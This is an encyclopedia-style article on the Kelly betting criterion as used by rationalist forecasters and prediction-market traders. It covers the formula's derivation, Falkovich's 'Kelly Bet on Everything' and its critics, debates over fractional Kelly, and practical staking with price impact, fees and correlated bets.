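# Kelly betting among forecasters and rationalist prediction-market traders

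## The Kelly rule and Falkovich's case for using it everywhere

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet. The bettor stakes a share of the bankroll, the money set aside for betting, and chooses the share that makes the bankroll grow fastest over a long run of bets. John Larry Kelly Jr. of Bell Labs published the rule in 1956, in a paper on information theory. According to Lynn's online tutorial, *The Kelly Criterion*, Bernoulli had advised maximising the expected logarithm of wealth centuries before, but for single bets, and Kelly worked out what happens over a series. The mathematician Edward Thorp later applied the rule to blackjack and finance. Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, still defines it as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

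The rule has a following among rationalists, the writers and readers around the web forum LessWrong, who like to put numerical probabilities on their beliefs and sometimes bet money on them. Some of them trade on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet mana, a play currency that can't be exchanged for cash. Polymarket is a prediction market that uses real money. Metaculus users submit probabilities without stakes and earn scores for accuracy. They don't buy shares, as the organisation stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth*.

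### From a belief to a stake

A prediction market sells shares in the answer to a question. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, while a NO share pays 1 only if the event does not happen. Someone who buys YES at 0.65 risks 0.65 to gain 0.35 and would break even on average if the event had a 65% chance, so traders read the price as a probability. Let m be the market price and p the bettor's own probability, or belief. When p is above m, a bettor who buys YES expects a profit of (p − m)/m on each unit staked, which is called the edge.

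A bettor with an edge maximizes expected profit by staking the whole bankroll, but anyone who does so repeatedly will eventually lose it all. Kelly instead considered how the bankroll grows over many bets. If a bettor always stakes the same share, each win multiplies the bankroll by one factor and each loss by another. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into a sum, and over many bets the average term approaches its expected value. In a passage that Lynn quotes, Kelly gave this as his reason for using the logarithm and denied that it had anything to do with how a gambler values money. LessWrong writers have since disagreed on this point.

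Take a bankroll of 1. Spending a share f of it on YES buys f/m shares, which leaves the bettor with 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and 1 − f if it does not. The growth rate, the expected change in the logarithm of the bankroll per bet, is therefore

G(f) = p·ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f)

This curve bends downward everywhere, so its peak lies where the slope is zero:

p(1/m − 1)/(1 − f + f/m) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

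Multiplying out gives p(1 − m)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(m + f(1 − m)). The terms in f add up to f(1 − m) and the remaining terms to p − m, so

f = (p − m)/(1 − m)

This stake is full Kelly. A bettor whose belief is below the price buys NO shares instead. A NO share costs 1 − m and wins with probability 1 − p, so the same calculation gives f = (m − p)/m. When belief and price are equal, the stake is zero.

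The m in the formula must be the price the bettor actually pays. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. In the example from Polymarket's *Prices Orderbook*, these are 0.34 and 0.40, so the site shows 0.37 but a buyer pays 0.40. A bettor who puts the probability at 45% would stake 12.7% of the bankroll at the displayed price but only 8.3% at the real one, before allowing for fees or the time the money stays tied up.

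Now suppose the belief is 60% and the price 0.50. Full Kelly is 0.10/0.50, or 20% of the bankroll. Half that stake and double that stake compare with it as follows:

| Stake | Bankroll after a win | After a loss | Growth rate per bet | After 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.10 | × 0.90 | 1.5% | × 4.5 |
| 20% | × 1.20 | × 0.80 | 2.0% | × 7.5 |
| 40% | × 1.40 | × 0.60 | −0.2% | × 0.78 |

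Half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth, with much smaller swings. Twice the Kelly stake loses money slowly, even though each 40% bet raises expected wealth by 8%. That average comes from a few very lucky runs, while a bettor who wins the expected 60 times in 100 ends up poorer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Kelly Criterion* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that the bankroll does not grow at twice Kelly and tends to shrink beyond that. Many bettors leave themselves a margin by staking a fixed fraction of the full Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly.

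### Kelly wealth as a forecasting score

A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount has their wealth multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. In the example, these factors are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the same two formulas apply to a bettor who buys NO.

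The logarithms of these factors connect Kelly betting to the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever then happened. The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes 80% would expect 0.68 from an honest report and 0.80 from claiming certainty. Since ln(p/m) = ln p − ln m, a Kelly bettor's log growth on each question equals the bettor's log score minus the market's. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, states the same identity for a gambler and a bookmaker. These differences add up from question to question, so an average lead of 0.02 over a hundred questions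 multiplies the bankroll by about 7.4. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts, adopts the log score for this reason and treats it as equivalent to wealth growth.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a bettor's expected log growth as the market's distance from the true probabilities minus the bettor's distance from them. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. Bettors can therefore expect to grow richer if they are closer to the truth than the price is, and poorer if they are further away. If the true chance in the example were 55%, halfway between the belief of 60% and the price of 0.50, the 20% stake would give an expected log growth of almost exactly zero.

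The match holds only for the log score, so a good Brier record doesn't guarantee a profit under Kelly staking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster says 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster beats the market on the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. But a Kelly bettor with those beliefs, who spreads the bankroll over the answers in proportion to belief, loses 28% of it on average. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast probabilities are the true ones. On the log score, the forecaster trails the market by about 0.64, because the forecaster gave the most likely answer 4% and the market gave it 10%.

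Kelly betting is also tied to Bayes' theorem. Beygelzimer and colleagues imagine a market in which everyone bets full Kelly and takes the price as given. The price that balances buyers and sellers is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each payout moves wealth between traders just as Bayes' theorem moves credence between hypotheses. They also prove that, even in the worst case, a market of 100 traders who start equally rich ends with a total log score at most ln 100, about 4.6, behind the best trader's, however many questions it runs.

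### "Kelly Bet on Everything"

Jacob Falkovich applied the Kelly rule far beyond markets in *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020), which he posted on his blog, Putanumonit, and on LessWrong. He states the rule as staking a percentage of the bankroll equal to your expected edge. A bet with a 55% chance of winning has an edge of 55% − 45% = 10%, so the stake should be 10% of the bankroll, "assuming equal amounts wagered and won". He grants that people may have reasons to bet less in practice, for instance when they are unsure of their edge.

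Falkovich expects readers to find even this too wild, since it means betting half the bankroll on a 75% chance. He answers that Kelly is cautious because it maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll rather than its expected size. By his test, someone with $1,000 who would risk at most $750 for an equal chance to win $3,000 is "logarithmic in dollars" and should bet Kelly. A loss would leave $250, a quarter of the starting sum, and a win would leave $4,000, four times the starting sum, so the two changes cancel on a logarithmic scale. Such a person is therefore indifferent between staking $750 and not betting. Full Kelly for an even chance at four-to-one odds is only $375. A reader who took $750 as the recommended stake would be betting exactly twice Kelly, with no expected growth in the logarithm of the bankroll.

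Falkovich extends the Kelly rule from money to the rest of life. He argues that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, and that a new friend is worth perhaps a tenth as much to someone with ten friends as to someone with one. Doubling a blog's readership, he says, is about equally hard and equally valuable at any size. He concludes that for most things people should work out what their bankroll is, find where they have an edge, and bet the Kelly amount. He once quit a job, was offered a 30% raise to come back, asked for 50% and got it. Once he had a circle of friends, he began to host odd events that might flop and lose him goodwill. As a beginner in stand-up comedy, he performed at shows that gave stage time to anyone who brought three or four paying guests, so his bankroll was the number of friends willing to humour him and his edge was how funny he was. He applies the same reasoning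 to romance, psychedelics, reputation and having children.

Falkovich writes that the essay came from frustration with his friends. Those with the most slack in their lives were also the most averse to risk. They had savings but stayed for years in jobs they hated, and they complained of a dull social life without changing it. They credited their modest success to caution, but he thinks they owed it to being much cleverer than the people they grew up with.

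### The reviews and Falkovich's reply

LessWrong runs a yearly review in which users vote for older posts that made a significant intellectual contribution. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) reports that users nominated 400 posts, reviewed 121 and cast votes from 211 accounts. Falkovich's essay received two formal reviews.

One reviewer objected that the rule as Falkovich words it is right only at even odds. The correct version, in Mowshowitz's wording, is to bet so that you are trying to *win* a percentage of the bankroll equal to your edge. Suppose the market price is 25% and the bettor believes the probability is 50%. Each unit staked has an expected profit of one unit, so the edge is 100%, and a stake equal to the edge would put the entire bankroll on a 50% chance. Full Kelly is 0.25/0.75, or one third of the bankroll. Falkovich's subtraction also gives the wrong stake, since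 50% − 50% is zero, which would mean no bet. The reviewer added that stakes calculated by Falkovich's rule can lower the expected logarithm of wealth, and recommended strongly against including the essay without a correction.

Two bets in Lynn's tutorial support the reviewer's point. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time, at even money, and a loaded die that shows six 20% of the time, at five to one, both have an edge of 20%. Full Kelly is 20% of the bankroll on the coin but 4% on the die, because the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the odds. Staking 20% on the die would shrink the bankroll by about 4% per roll.

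Falkovich replied that he uses "edge" to cover the payout as well as the chance of winning, and that this is how people normally use the word. He said that no one who is offered five to one on a die would claim a 67% edge in guessing that a given number will not come up. He did not want to clutter the explanation, so he added a link to the exact formula, and he offered to edit the text if the essay's selection depended on it. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because in the example of the 25% price, the edge of 100% already includes the payout and still does not equal the stake. A reader's suggested fix, inserting the words about trying to win, would have added one phrase.

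Raemon, the other reviewer, thought the mathematics "pretty fuzzy" and doubted that it added much to the argument, since Falkovich could have used the same examples to tell people to be less risk averse. Raemon suspected that for most readers the formula is a "vague tribal signifier" that the advice can be trusted. Raemon still liked its inclusion, comparing Kelly to an idealised Bayes' theorem for action instead of belief, and wished for a version that worked through one or two of the life examples in numbers.

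The Kelly formula would be hard to apply to most everyday decisions. It requires a bankroll that the bettor can divide, a probability and the odds, and the growth argument also requires winnings to be in the same currency as the stake. A prediction-market share provides everything except the probability. Investments come close, but readers disagreed even about what counts as the bankroll. One commenter on Putanumonit wanted to include future earnings, so that a graduate with no savings and $5 million of expected lifetime pay should bet $500,000 on a 55% chance of doubling the money.

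The pay negotiation involved known amounts, but Falkovich could not choose to risk only part of his raise. If a refusal had sent him to another job at his old salary, he was risking the 30% raise for a further 20 points. A person with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of income is worth the same, would have wanted roughly a 65% chance of a yes. With the comedy shows, the bankroll can be counted, since each night used up three or four friends, but being funny has no numerical measure, and a good set earned invitations, not more friends to bring.

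Friendship, romance, sanity and reputation have no unit of measurement to start from. Falkovich's example of someone who staked his reputation well is the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose 2015 blog comment about dating drew a wave of hostile articles and then a widely read defence by the blogger Scott Alexander. Falkovich says Aaronson expected neither, so Aaronson can hardly have estimated the odds. Having a child is also a single bet, and nobody can set its size at 20%.

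Some readers thought the missing numbers made the advice too timid. One commenter argued that people should bet at least the Kelly amount because life has many bankrolls that back each other up. Friends will lend a sofa to someone who has lost a job, and a failed invitation in a large city does almost no harm. Another answered that prison or death takes all the bankrolls at once. A third pointed out that people with poor job prospects or poor social skills may well have a negative edge, in which case they should bet nothing. Falkovich's friends may have had the edge he saw in them, but the formula requires the edge as an input, and the essay's evidence for it is his own good opinion of them.

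## Arguments for staking less or more than Kelly

Mowshowitz thinks that almost nobody should stake the full Kelly amount. His 2018 post on the criterion treats it as an upper limit for anyone growing a bankroll they could not replace, and puts the sane range at 25% to 50% of it. Full Kelly is correct, he writes, only under eight conditions, and at least seven of them almost never hold. Some of the failures are reasons to stake more:

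| Full Kelly assumes that the bettor... | Mowshowitz's view of the usual case | What this argues for |
|---|---|---|
| cares only about long-run growth | Extra money loses its value more slowly than that | Larger stakes |
| would find losing everything infinitely bad | The bettor would live | Larger stakes |
| has no fixed costs | Costs, including time, make a tiny bankroll hardly worth tending | Larger stakes, if profit is the aim |
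| faces no minimum or maximum stake | There is always a maximum | Depends on the limit |
| will have endless chances to bet with an edge | Chances run out | Larger stakes, if extra money keeps its value |
| can change the bankroll only by betting | The bettor can usually earn more and add it | Larger stakes |
| can handle the swings | The bettor can't | Smaller stakes |
| knows the edge exactly | The bettor doesn't | Smaller stakes |

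A limit on winnings can make the best stake much smaller than the Kelly stake. One reader of the post proposed a game in which two players start with $10 each and bet at even money for at most 100 rounds, and the first player has a 60% chance of winning each round. The first player can win at most the opponent's $10, so doesn't need to win it quickly. The Kelly opening bet is $2, but another reader calculated that the best opening bet is under a dollar, and that the best strategy leaves the first player with $19.56 on average, compared with $18.87 for Kelly.

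Mowshowitz gives the most weight to bettors' uncertainty about their edge. Bettors who overestimate a real edge can stake so much that they lose money overall, while those who underestimate it still get rich, but more slowly.

### The cost of a wrong belief

If the true chance of an event is t, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate, the market's distance from the truth minus the bettor's own, is

t·ln(p/m) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)) = KL(t‖m) − KL(t‖p)

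KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

KL(t‖x) = t·ln(t/x) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − t)/(1 − x))

It is zero when x equals t and grows as x moves away from t in either direction. With a true chance of 60% and a market price of 0.50, different beliefs lead to these results:

| Belief | Full Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Half Kelly stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1.5% | 5% | 0.9% |
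| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 60% | −8.5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The bettor who puts the probability of YES at 70% is right that YES is underpriced, but still loses money betting full Kelly. At half Kelly, even the bettor who puts it at 80% makes money.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions under uncertainty* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives the growth rate for small stakes near even odds as 2(δ² − ξ²), where δ is the amount by which the true chance exceeds one half and ξ is the error in the bettor's estimate. A bettor whose error is larger than δ loses money, or stays out if the error makes the bet look bad. When the typical error is as large as δ, the formula gives the bettor about a quarter of the growth that perfect knowledge would bring. Aldous and Bruss write that they found it difficult to improve on this by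 allowing for error, but when the typical error is that large, halving every stake would make the bankroll grow about two and a half times as fast.

### Fractional Kelly as averaging with the market

Staking a fraction α of the Kelly amount is the same as staking full Kelly on a belief that lies between the bettor's and the market's. For a YES share,

α(p − m)/(1 − m) = ([αp + (1 − α)m] − m)/(1 − m)

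The right-hand side is the full Kelly stake for someone whose belief is αp + (1 − α)m. The same step works for NO shares, where α(m − p)/m = (m − [αp + (1 − α)m])/m. So a bettor who believes 70% and bets half Kelly at a price of 0.50 stakes the same fraction of their bankroll as a full Kelly bettor who believes 60%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues use this identity to justify fractional Kelly, which bettors had mostly adopted for ad hoc reasons. If a bettor's belief rests on ten observations and the bettor thinks the market has seen thirty others, Bayes' theorem gives the bettor's view a weight of 10/40, so the right stake is a quarter of Kelly.

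Before the 2020 US presidential election, the polling site FiveThirtyEight put Joe Biden's chance of winning at about 90%, while betting markets put it near 60%. In *2020 election prediction markets versus polling modeling*, written after the election, Mowshowitz (2020) expected that if the model gave 90% and the market 62% in 2024, his own estimate would "again be on the order of 80%". That estimate gives the model a weight of (0.80 − 0.62)/(0.90 − 0.62), or about 0.64. At a market price of 62%, a full Kelly bettor would stake 74% of the bankroll using the model's probability alone and 47% using Mowshowitz's blended estimate.

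He varied the weight he gave the model. If the model had one candidate at 62% and the market had the other at 62%, he would call the race even, which gives the model a weight of one half. Earlier in a campaign he would trust the market more. If the market was at 90% and the model only at 62%, he would suspect that the election would not be free and fair, rather than average the two.

Averaging can also go wrong when two people have different evidence for the same claim. In the LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly*, SimonM (2021) imagines that one person has found a bloody sock and puts the chance that Bob is the killer at 40%, while Alice has overheard a conversation and puts it at 20%. Someone who learns both facts might put the chance above 40%. A trader who sees only a price can't easily tell which facts it already reflects.

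Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out that when everyone in a market bets a fraction of Kelly, the price is still an average of traders' beliefs, but each belief is weighted by the trader's wealth times their Kelly fraction. They simulated 100 traders with fixed, random beliefs who bet 150 times on an event with a true chance of 50%. When all the traders staked full Kelly, the price closely followed the event's observed frequency, because money passed from inaccurate traders to accurate ones. Wealth stayed more evenly spread when they all staked a fifth of Kelly, and the price kept swinging with recent results.

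A trader among perfectly rational opponents should stake nothing, since the price would already reflect at least as much information as the trader has. Most people should probably stake only a small fraction of the Kelly bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite ProbabilitySports, an online contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. They suggest that bettors learn what fraction to use by giving their own forecasts and the market's equal weight at first, then shifting weight to whichever is more accurate. This is equivalent to keeping half the bankroll in cash, betting full Kelly with the other half and never topping it up. The bettor can lose at most half the bankroll, and if the bettor's beliefs are good, the betting half will grow to become most of the total.

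Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, came close to the same arrangement while arguing for bigger bets. Rationalists have a norm of "bet or update", which says that two people who disagree should either agree on a probability or bet. They usually bet small sums, which Demski thought was little better than not betting. He proposed "Kelly bet or update" instead, under which people who won't stake the Kelly amount should either admit that the probability they stated isn't what they believe or explain why their utility isn't roughly logarithmic.

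Demski first thought that self-doubt could not justify fractional Kelly. A bettor who is 90% sure of a model might, as a worst case, multiply its probabilities by 0.9. A forecast of 85% would become 76.5%, and the bettor would refuse to buy YES at 0.80, whereas a fractional Kelly bettor would still buy some. Another user, Liam Donovan, replied that if the model is wrong, the sensible fallback is the market's probability, not zero. Demski accepted this, but pointed out that a quarter-Kelly bettor then gives their own view only 25% credence, and should ask whether that is what they think.

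Demski still felt that Kelly betting with his savings was too risky. He suggested opening a separate fund of perhaps $100, betting full Kelly with it and never adding money. He called this "sort of like fractional Kelly", which he had just argued was irrational. But his plan is the learning rule of Beygelzimer and colleagues with a lower starting weight. For someone with $10,000 in savings, a $100 fund gives a starting weight of 1%, which rises only if the bets make money.

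### Whether uncertainty alone lowers the stake

SimonM gives a separate reason for staking less, which is that the bettor's probability is itself uncertain. The argument comes from Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013), which holds the true chance fixed and lets the bettor's estimate vary at random around it. The bettor calculates the Kelly stake from the estimate and multiplies it by a shrinkage factor k. The k that gives the highest average growth is always below one. The shrunken stakes did better than raw Kelly on simulated bets and on tennis-betting data.

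SimonM states their approximate rule as k = 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), where SR is the gap between belief and price divided by the standard deviation of the estimate. With a belief of 70%, a price of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 20 points, SR is 1, so the rule gives half Kelly. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, recomputed the exact curves for this case and also got about half. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best stake was nearly full Kelly. Morse was uneasy about the method, which seemed to him neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

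Demski made that complaint precise in the comments on SimonM's post. Expected log growth is linear in the probability, so only the average probability matters. Suppose the price is 0.50 and a bettor thinks the chance is either 50% or 70%, with equal credence. A 20% stake has a growth rate of −2.0% in the first case and 6.1% in the second, which averages 2.0%. A bettor who is certain the chance is 60% gets the same growth rate. The two bettors' rates also match at every other stake, so their best stake is the same.

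SimonM answered that overestimating the chance of winning hurts a bettor more than underestimating it, and that the right test is to fix the true chance and average over the estimates a bettor might have made. Demski called this a God's-eye view, because bettors know their estimate but not the true chance, and argued that they should average over the chances that fit what they know.

Each is right about a different kind of estimate. Aldous and Bruss distinguish *unbiased* estimates, which average out to the true chance across events that share that chance, from *calibrated* ones, where events that a forecaster puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. They treat the two as nearly the same when errors are small. The difference matters for betting because the gap between belief and price is often small too.

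For example, a forecaster might bet on questions priced at 0.50 whose true chances are equally likely to be 40% or 60%, with estimates equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low. The estimates are unbiased, since they average 60% for events with a true chance of 60%. But the forecaster says 70% only when the true chance is 60%. Full Kelly on that 70% loses 0.2% per bet and half Kelly gains 2.0%, as Baker and McHale's argument implies. A forecaster who keeps records would notice the pattern, correct the 70% to 60% and stake full Kelly on that, which is the same bet as half Kelly on 70%. Correcting the belief and then halving the stake would reduce growth to 1.5%.

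Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, proves a general version for small edges. The best fraction of the Kelly stake on a raw estimate is s²/(s² + τ²), where s² measures the size of the true edges among the candidate bets and τ² the size of the estimation error. Full Kelly on the raw estimate is never optimal, and it loses money when τ² is larger than s². Staking the best fraction is equivalent to staking full Kelly on the posterior mean, which already allows for estimation error, so a bettor who applies the fraction to the posterior mean corrects for the same error twice.

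SimonM ends by advising bettors to adjust their belief for what the market knows, then cut the Kelly fraction for the remaining uncertainty. If the first adjustment is complete, this shrinks the stake twice. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market trading agent that may have the same problem. It stakes a quarter of Kelly because its probability is only an estimate, but one of its two forecasting modules has already blended the estimate with the market price.

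SimonM insisted that the argument assumes a calibrated bettor, which Demski took as conceding the point. One of SimonM's examples shows why overall calibration is not enough. Suppose half of all events happen, and a market correctly prices each one at either 0.20 or 0.80. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. At a price of 0.80, they would bet 37.5% of their bankroll on NO, with a growth rate of −19% per bet. Demski replied that this bettor is in trouble because they face someone who knows more, not because they are uncertain. The probability used in the Kelly formula must be calibrated among questions with the same price, and very few people have records detailed enough to check that.

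Shrinkage is therefore right for the raw output of a model, for a belief formed before looking at the price, and for a trader who picks the markets where the disagreement looks largest. Those are the markets where the trader is most likely to have made a mistake. Shrinkage is also right for people who dislike the swings. A bettor who stakes 20% on a 60% chance loses almost half the bankroll after three losses in a row, which SimonM notes will happen about once in every 24 bets.

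### Logarithmic utility or repeated bets

The same two writers disagreed about why anyone should follow Kelly. SimonM (2021), in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, says that the rule is about repeated bets. An investment that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% has an average return of 5%. But one gain and one loss turn $100 into $90, so someone who keeps all their wealth in it will almost certainly go broke. Someone who keeps only 10% of their wealth in it gains 0.8% from the same gain and loss.

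Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, replied that repeated betting doesn't change the best strategy for someone who wants the highest expected wealth. The expected product of independent returns is the product of their expectations, so even over a hundred bets, that person should stake everything each time on the bet with the highest expected return. This leads to near-certain ruin and a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. Anyone who finds that plan absurd doesn't value money linearly.

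A commenter, johnswentworth, made the best argument for SimonM's side. When returns multiply and bets are independent, the probability that Kelly beats any essentially different strategy approaches one over the long run. Kelly also does best at the median and at every other fixed percentile. The argument fails for many high-frequency traders because they could not place larger trades if they had more money.

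Demski objected that the median is a poor guide to risk, because someone who maximises it does not care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. He had hoped to show that a long series of bets pushes almost any cautious person towards logarithmic preferences, but gave this up after reading the economist Jan Mossin. Mossin had shown that people with certain other utility functions can also treat each bet as if it were their last, without their preferences becoming more logarithmic.

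Demski allowed one exception, SimonM's claim that no rival strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time, which would matter to people who mainly want to be richer than others. As stated, the claim is false for short runs. On a single even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, someone who stakes 21% of their bankroll has a 60% chance of finishing ahead of a Kelly bettor, who stakes 20%.

SimonM and Demski ended up with similar views. SimonM added "(just)" to the title, and Demski still thought Kelly was a decent rule of thumb, because there is separate evidence that people value money roughly logarithmically. Demski's account fits the formula better, since the growth argument persuades only people who already care more about the typical outcome than the average one. Demski's account also implies that people who value money differently should stake different amounts.

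### The case for larger stakes

One argument for staking more is that the logarithm gives too much weight to remote disasters. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) compares stakes based on an assumed distribution of returns with stakes based on a finite sample from it. Those based on the assumed distribution are often much smaller, and sometimes zero, because a Kelly bettor refuses any stake with even a minute chance of wiping out the bankroll, and a sample will often contain no such disaster. But a disaster missing from the sample can still happen, and the problem hardly affects prediction-market shares, where buyers can lose only what they paid.

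Donors may have another reason to stake more than Kelly, since they may value the last dollar they give almost as much as the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took this to an extreme in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said he would repeatedly accept a 51% chance of doubling the Earth against a 49% chance of destroying it. The chance that anything would be left after ten rounds is 1 in 840.

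*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, starts with a game in which a rich stranger offers even money on any stake. The player flips two fair coins and loses only if both land heads, so the chance of winning is 75%. Full Kelly stakes half of everything the player owns. Most people find that reckless, but the author thinks it is too timid, because Kelly's logarithmic utility treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad. But a young American doctor with a small student debt, for example, has no wealth and is not poor in any meaningful sense.

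If future earnings are worth 20% of present wealth, the player's total wealth is 1.2 times present wealth, and staking half of that total means staking 60% of present wealth. If future earnings are worth more than present wealth, the player should stake all of their present wealth. The Putanumonit commenter who said a graduate should count lifetime pay had the same idea.

Under this advice, a player who keeps losing stakes a larger share of their remaining money each time. A player with $100,000 and future earnings worth $20,000 stakes $60,000. After a loss, the formula calls for $30,000 of the remaining $40,000, and after a second loss it calls for more than the $10,000 the player has left.

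Some replies repeated the earlier dispute. One commenter warned that people who consistently overbet by enough will almost surely become poor, even as their expected utility rises sharply. The author answered that anyone who chooses the growth rate as the goal has already chosen logarithmic utility. Another commenter proposed adding future income to the bankroll and betting Kelly on the total. The author agreed that this is mathematically the same thing, so they accept the same rule and disagree about what belongs in the bankroll. A third thought the author would be less cavalier if the stake included the value of all his future earnings. The author, who is 33 and has two children, conceded that he would not go all in then.

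When someone raised Mowshowitz's and SimonM's warnings, the author agreed that they apply to real markets. The coin game has known odds, but a trader in a busy prediction market faces competent opponents and fees, and most people have a negative edge there. He advises young people with a safety net to stay out of prediction markets unless they find an absurdly good opportunity, and to take their risks on things like hiring a tutor or asking for more money before accepting a job.

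## Calculating a stake in a real market: price impact, correlated bets, fees and capital lockup

The formula (p − m)/(1 − m) gives the right stake for a trader who can buy any number of shares at the price m, has no other open bets, pays no fees and learns the result at once. Traders on real platforms rarely meet all of these conditions. They can still maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, but they have to include the actual costs and payouts in the calculation.

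### Price impact

Manifold users can trade with an automated pool of shares instead of waiting for another person to take the other side. The simplest pool of this kind, a constant-product market, holds y YES shares and n NO shares and keeps y times n fixed. The price of YES is n/(y + n). When someone spends s on YES, the market creates s new shares of each kind, adds them to the pool, and hands over enough YES shares to bring the product back to its old value. The buyer receives

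q = s + y·s/(n + s)

A buyer with a bankroll of W should therefore choose the s that maximises

p·ln(W − s + q) + (1 − p)·ln(W − s)

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 0.50, and a bettor with a bankroll of 1,000 thinks the chance is 60%. The ordinary formula gives a stake of 200. But spending 200 would push the price to 59%, and the bettor would pay an average of 0.545 per share, which reduces the growth rate to 0.3%. The best stake is 106. It buys 202 shares at an average of 0.525, moves the price to 55% and gives a growth rate of 1.0%. A bettor with ten times the bankroll should stake about 202, less than twice as much.

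A more general rule also covers order books, where a buyer who uses up the cheapest offer has to pay more for the next shares. Let H be the bettor's wealth if the event happens and L their wealth if it does not, counting the shares bought so far. The bettor should keep buying as long as the next share costs less than

p·L/(p·L + (1 − p)·H)

Before the first purchase H and L are equal, so this limit is p. Each purchase raises H and lowers L, so the limit falls as the price rises. In the example the two meet at 55%. A very rich bettor's H and L hardly change, so they should buy until the price almost equals their belief. If the bettor with 1,000 did the same, the stake would be 225 and the growth rate would be just below zero.

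### Manifolio

William Howard, a software engineer who traded on Manifold, found these calculations annoying enough that he sometimes skipped a bet or staked a token amount. When he did them by hand, he took about half the Kelly stake and dropped the bet if its expected return was much worse than that of his other positions. If the stake was far more than the market could absorb, he bet until the price roughly matched his own probability. In August 2023 he released Manifolio, a calculator that takes a Manifold market and the user's probability and calculates the stake, accounting for price impact. By the end of that month, 16 people besides Howard had used it to place bets worth 3,450 mana in total.

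Manifolio also accounts for the user's other open bets. It simulates up to 50,000 ways they could turn out, then looks for the new stake that gives the highest expected logarithm of wealth after all the bets resolve. Suppose a user has 1,000 mana in cash and positions worth another 1,000, thinks an outcome is 60% likely, and can buy shares in it at a fixed price of 0.50. If the positions are many small, unrelated bets, their total value will hardly vary, and the best stake is close to 20% of 2,000, or 400. If they are one large bet that is equally likely to double or become worthless, the best stake is 238, slightly more than 20% of the cash alone, which is 200.

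The simulation takes the market prices of the user's other positions as correct. Users with a real edge on those positions will on average end up richer than it predicts, so their calculated stakes are too small. It also treats all the outcomes as independent, which makes the stake too large when the bets tend to lose together. It assumes the user will hold every position until it resolves, but someone who could sell a position to raise cash can afford to stake more.

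Manifold has experimented with loans, which return some of the mana users have tied up in bets. A loan adds to a user's cash but not to their wealth, so Manifolio's stake falls between the Kelly share of cash minus loans and the Kelly share of net worth. Under strict Kelly, a user whose loans exceed their cash should not bet at all, because they would be ruined if every position failed. Manifolio still recommends a bet if the user avoids ruin in every simulated case, but even 50,000 simulations would usually miss a disaster with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

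A user later reported that the website no longer worked and would not accept links to user profiles, so traders may have to do the calculation themselves.

### Correlated bets

When Howard proposed the calculator, a commenter asked whether it would need the user's probabilities for all their markets, not just one. Howard agreed that a fully correct answer would mean rebalancing the whole portfolio with every new bet.

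Suppose a bettor can buy YES in two markets at 0.50 and believes 60% in both. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes, both bets win with probability 0.36 + 0.24ρ and both lose with probability 0.16 + 0.24ρ. In the remaining cases a gain and a loss cancel out. The best stake on each bet is

f = 0.1/(0.52 + 0.48ρ)

| Correlation | Best stake on each bet | Growth rate at the best stake | Growth rate with 20% on each |
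|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 35.7% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| 0 | 19.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | −0.2% |

When bets are independent, staking the single-bet Kelly fraction of 20% on each is almost exactly right. Two perfectly correlated bets amount to one bet, so staking 20% on each is double Kelly. When bets tend to offset each other, the right stake on each is larger than it would be for that bet alone.

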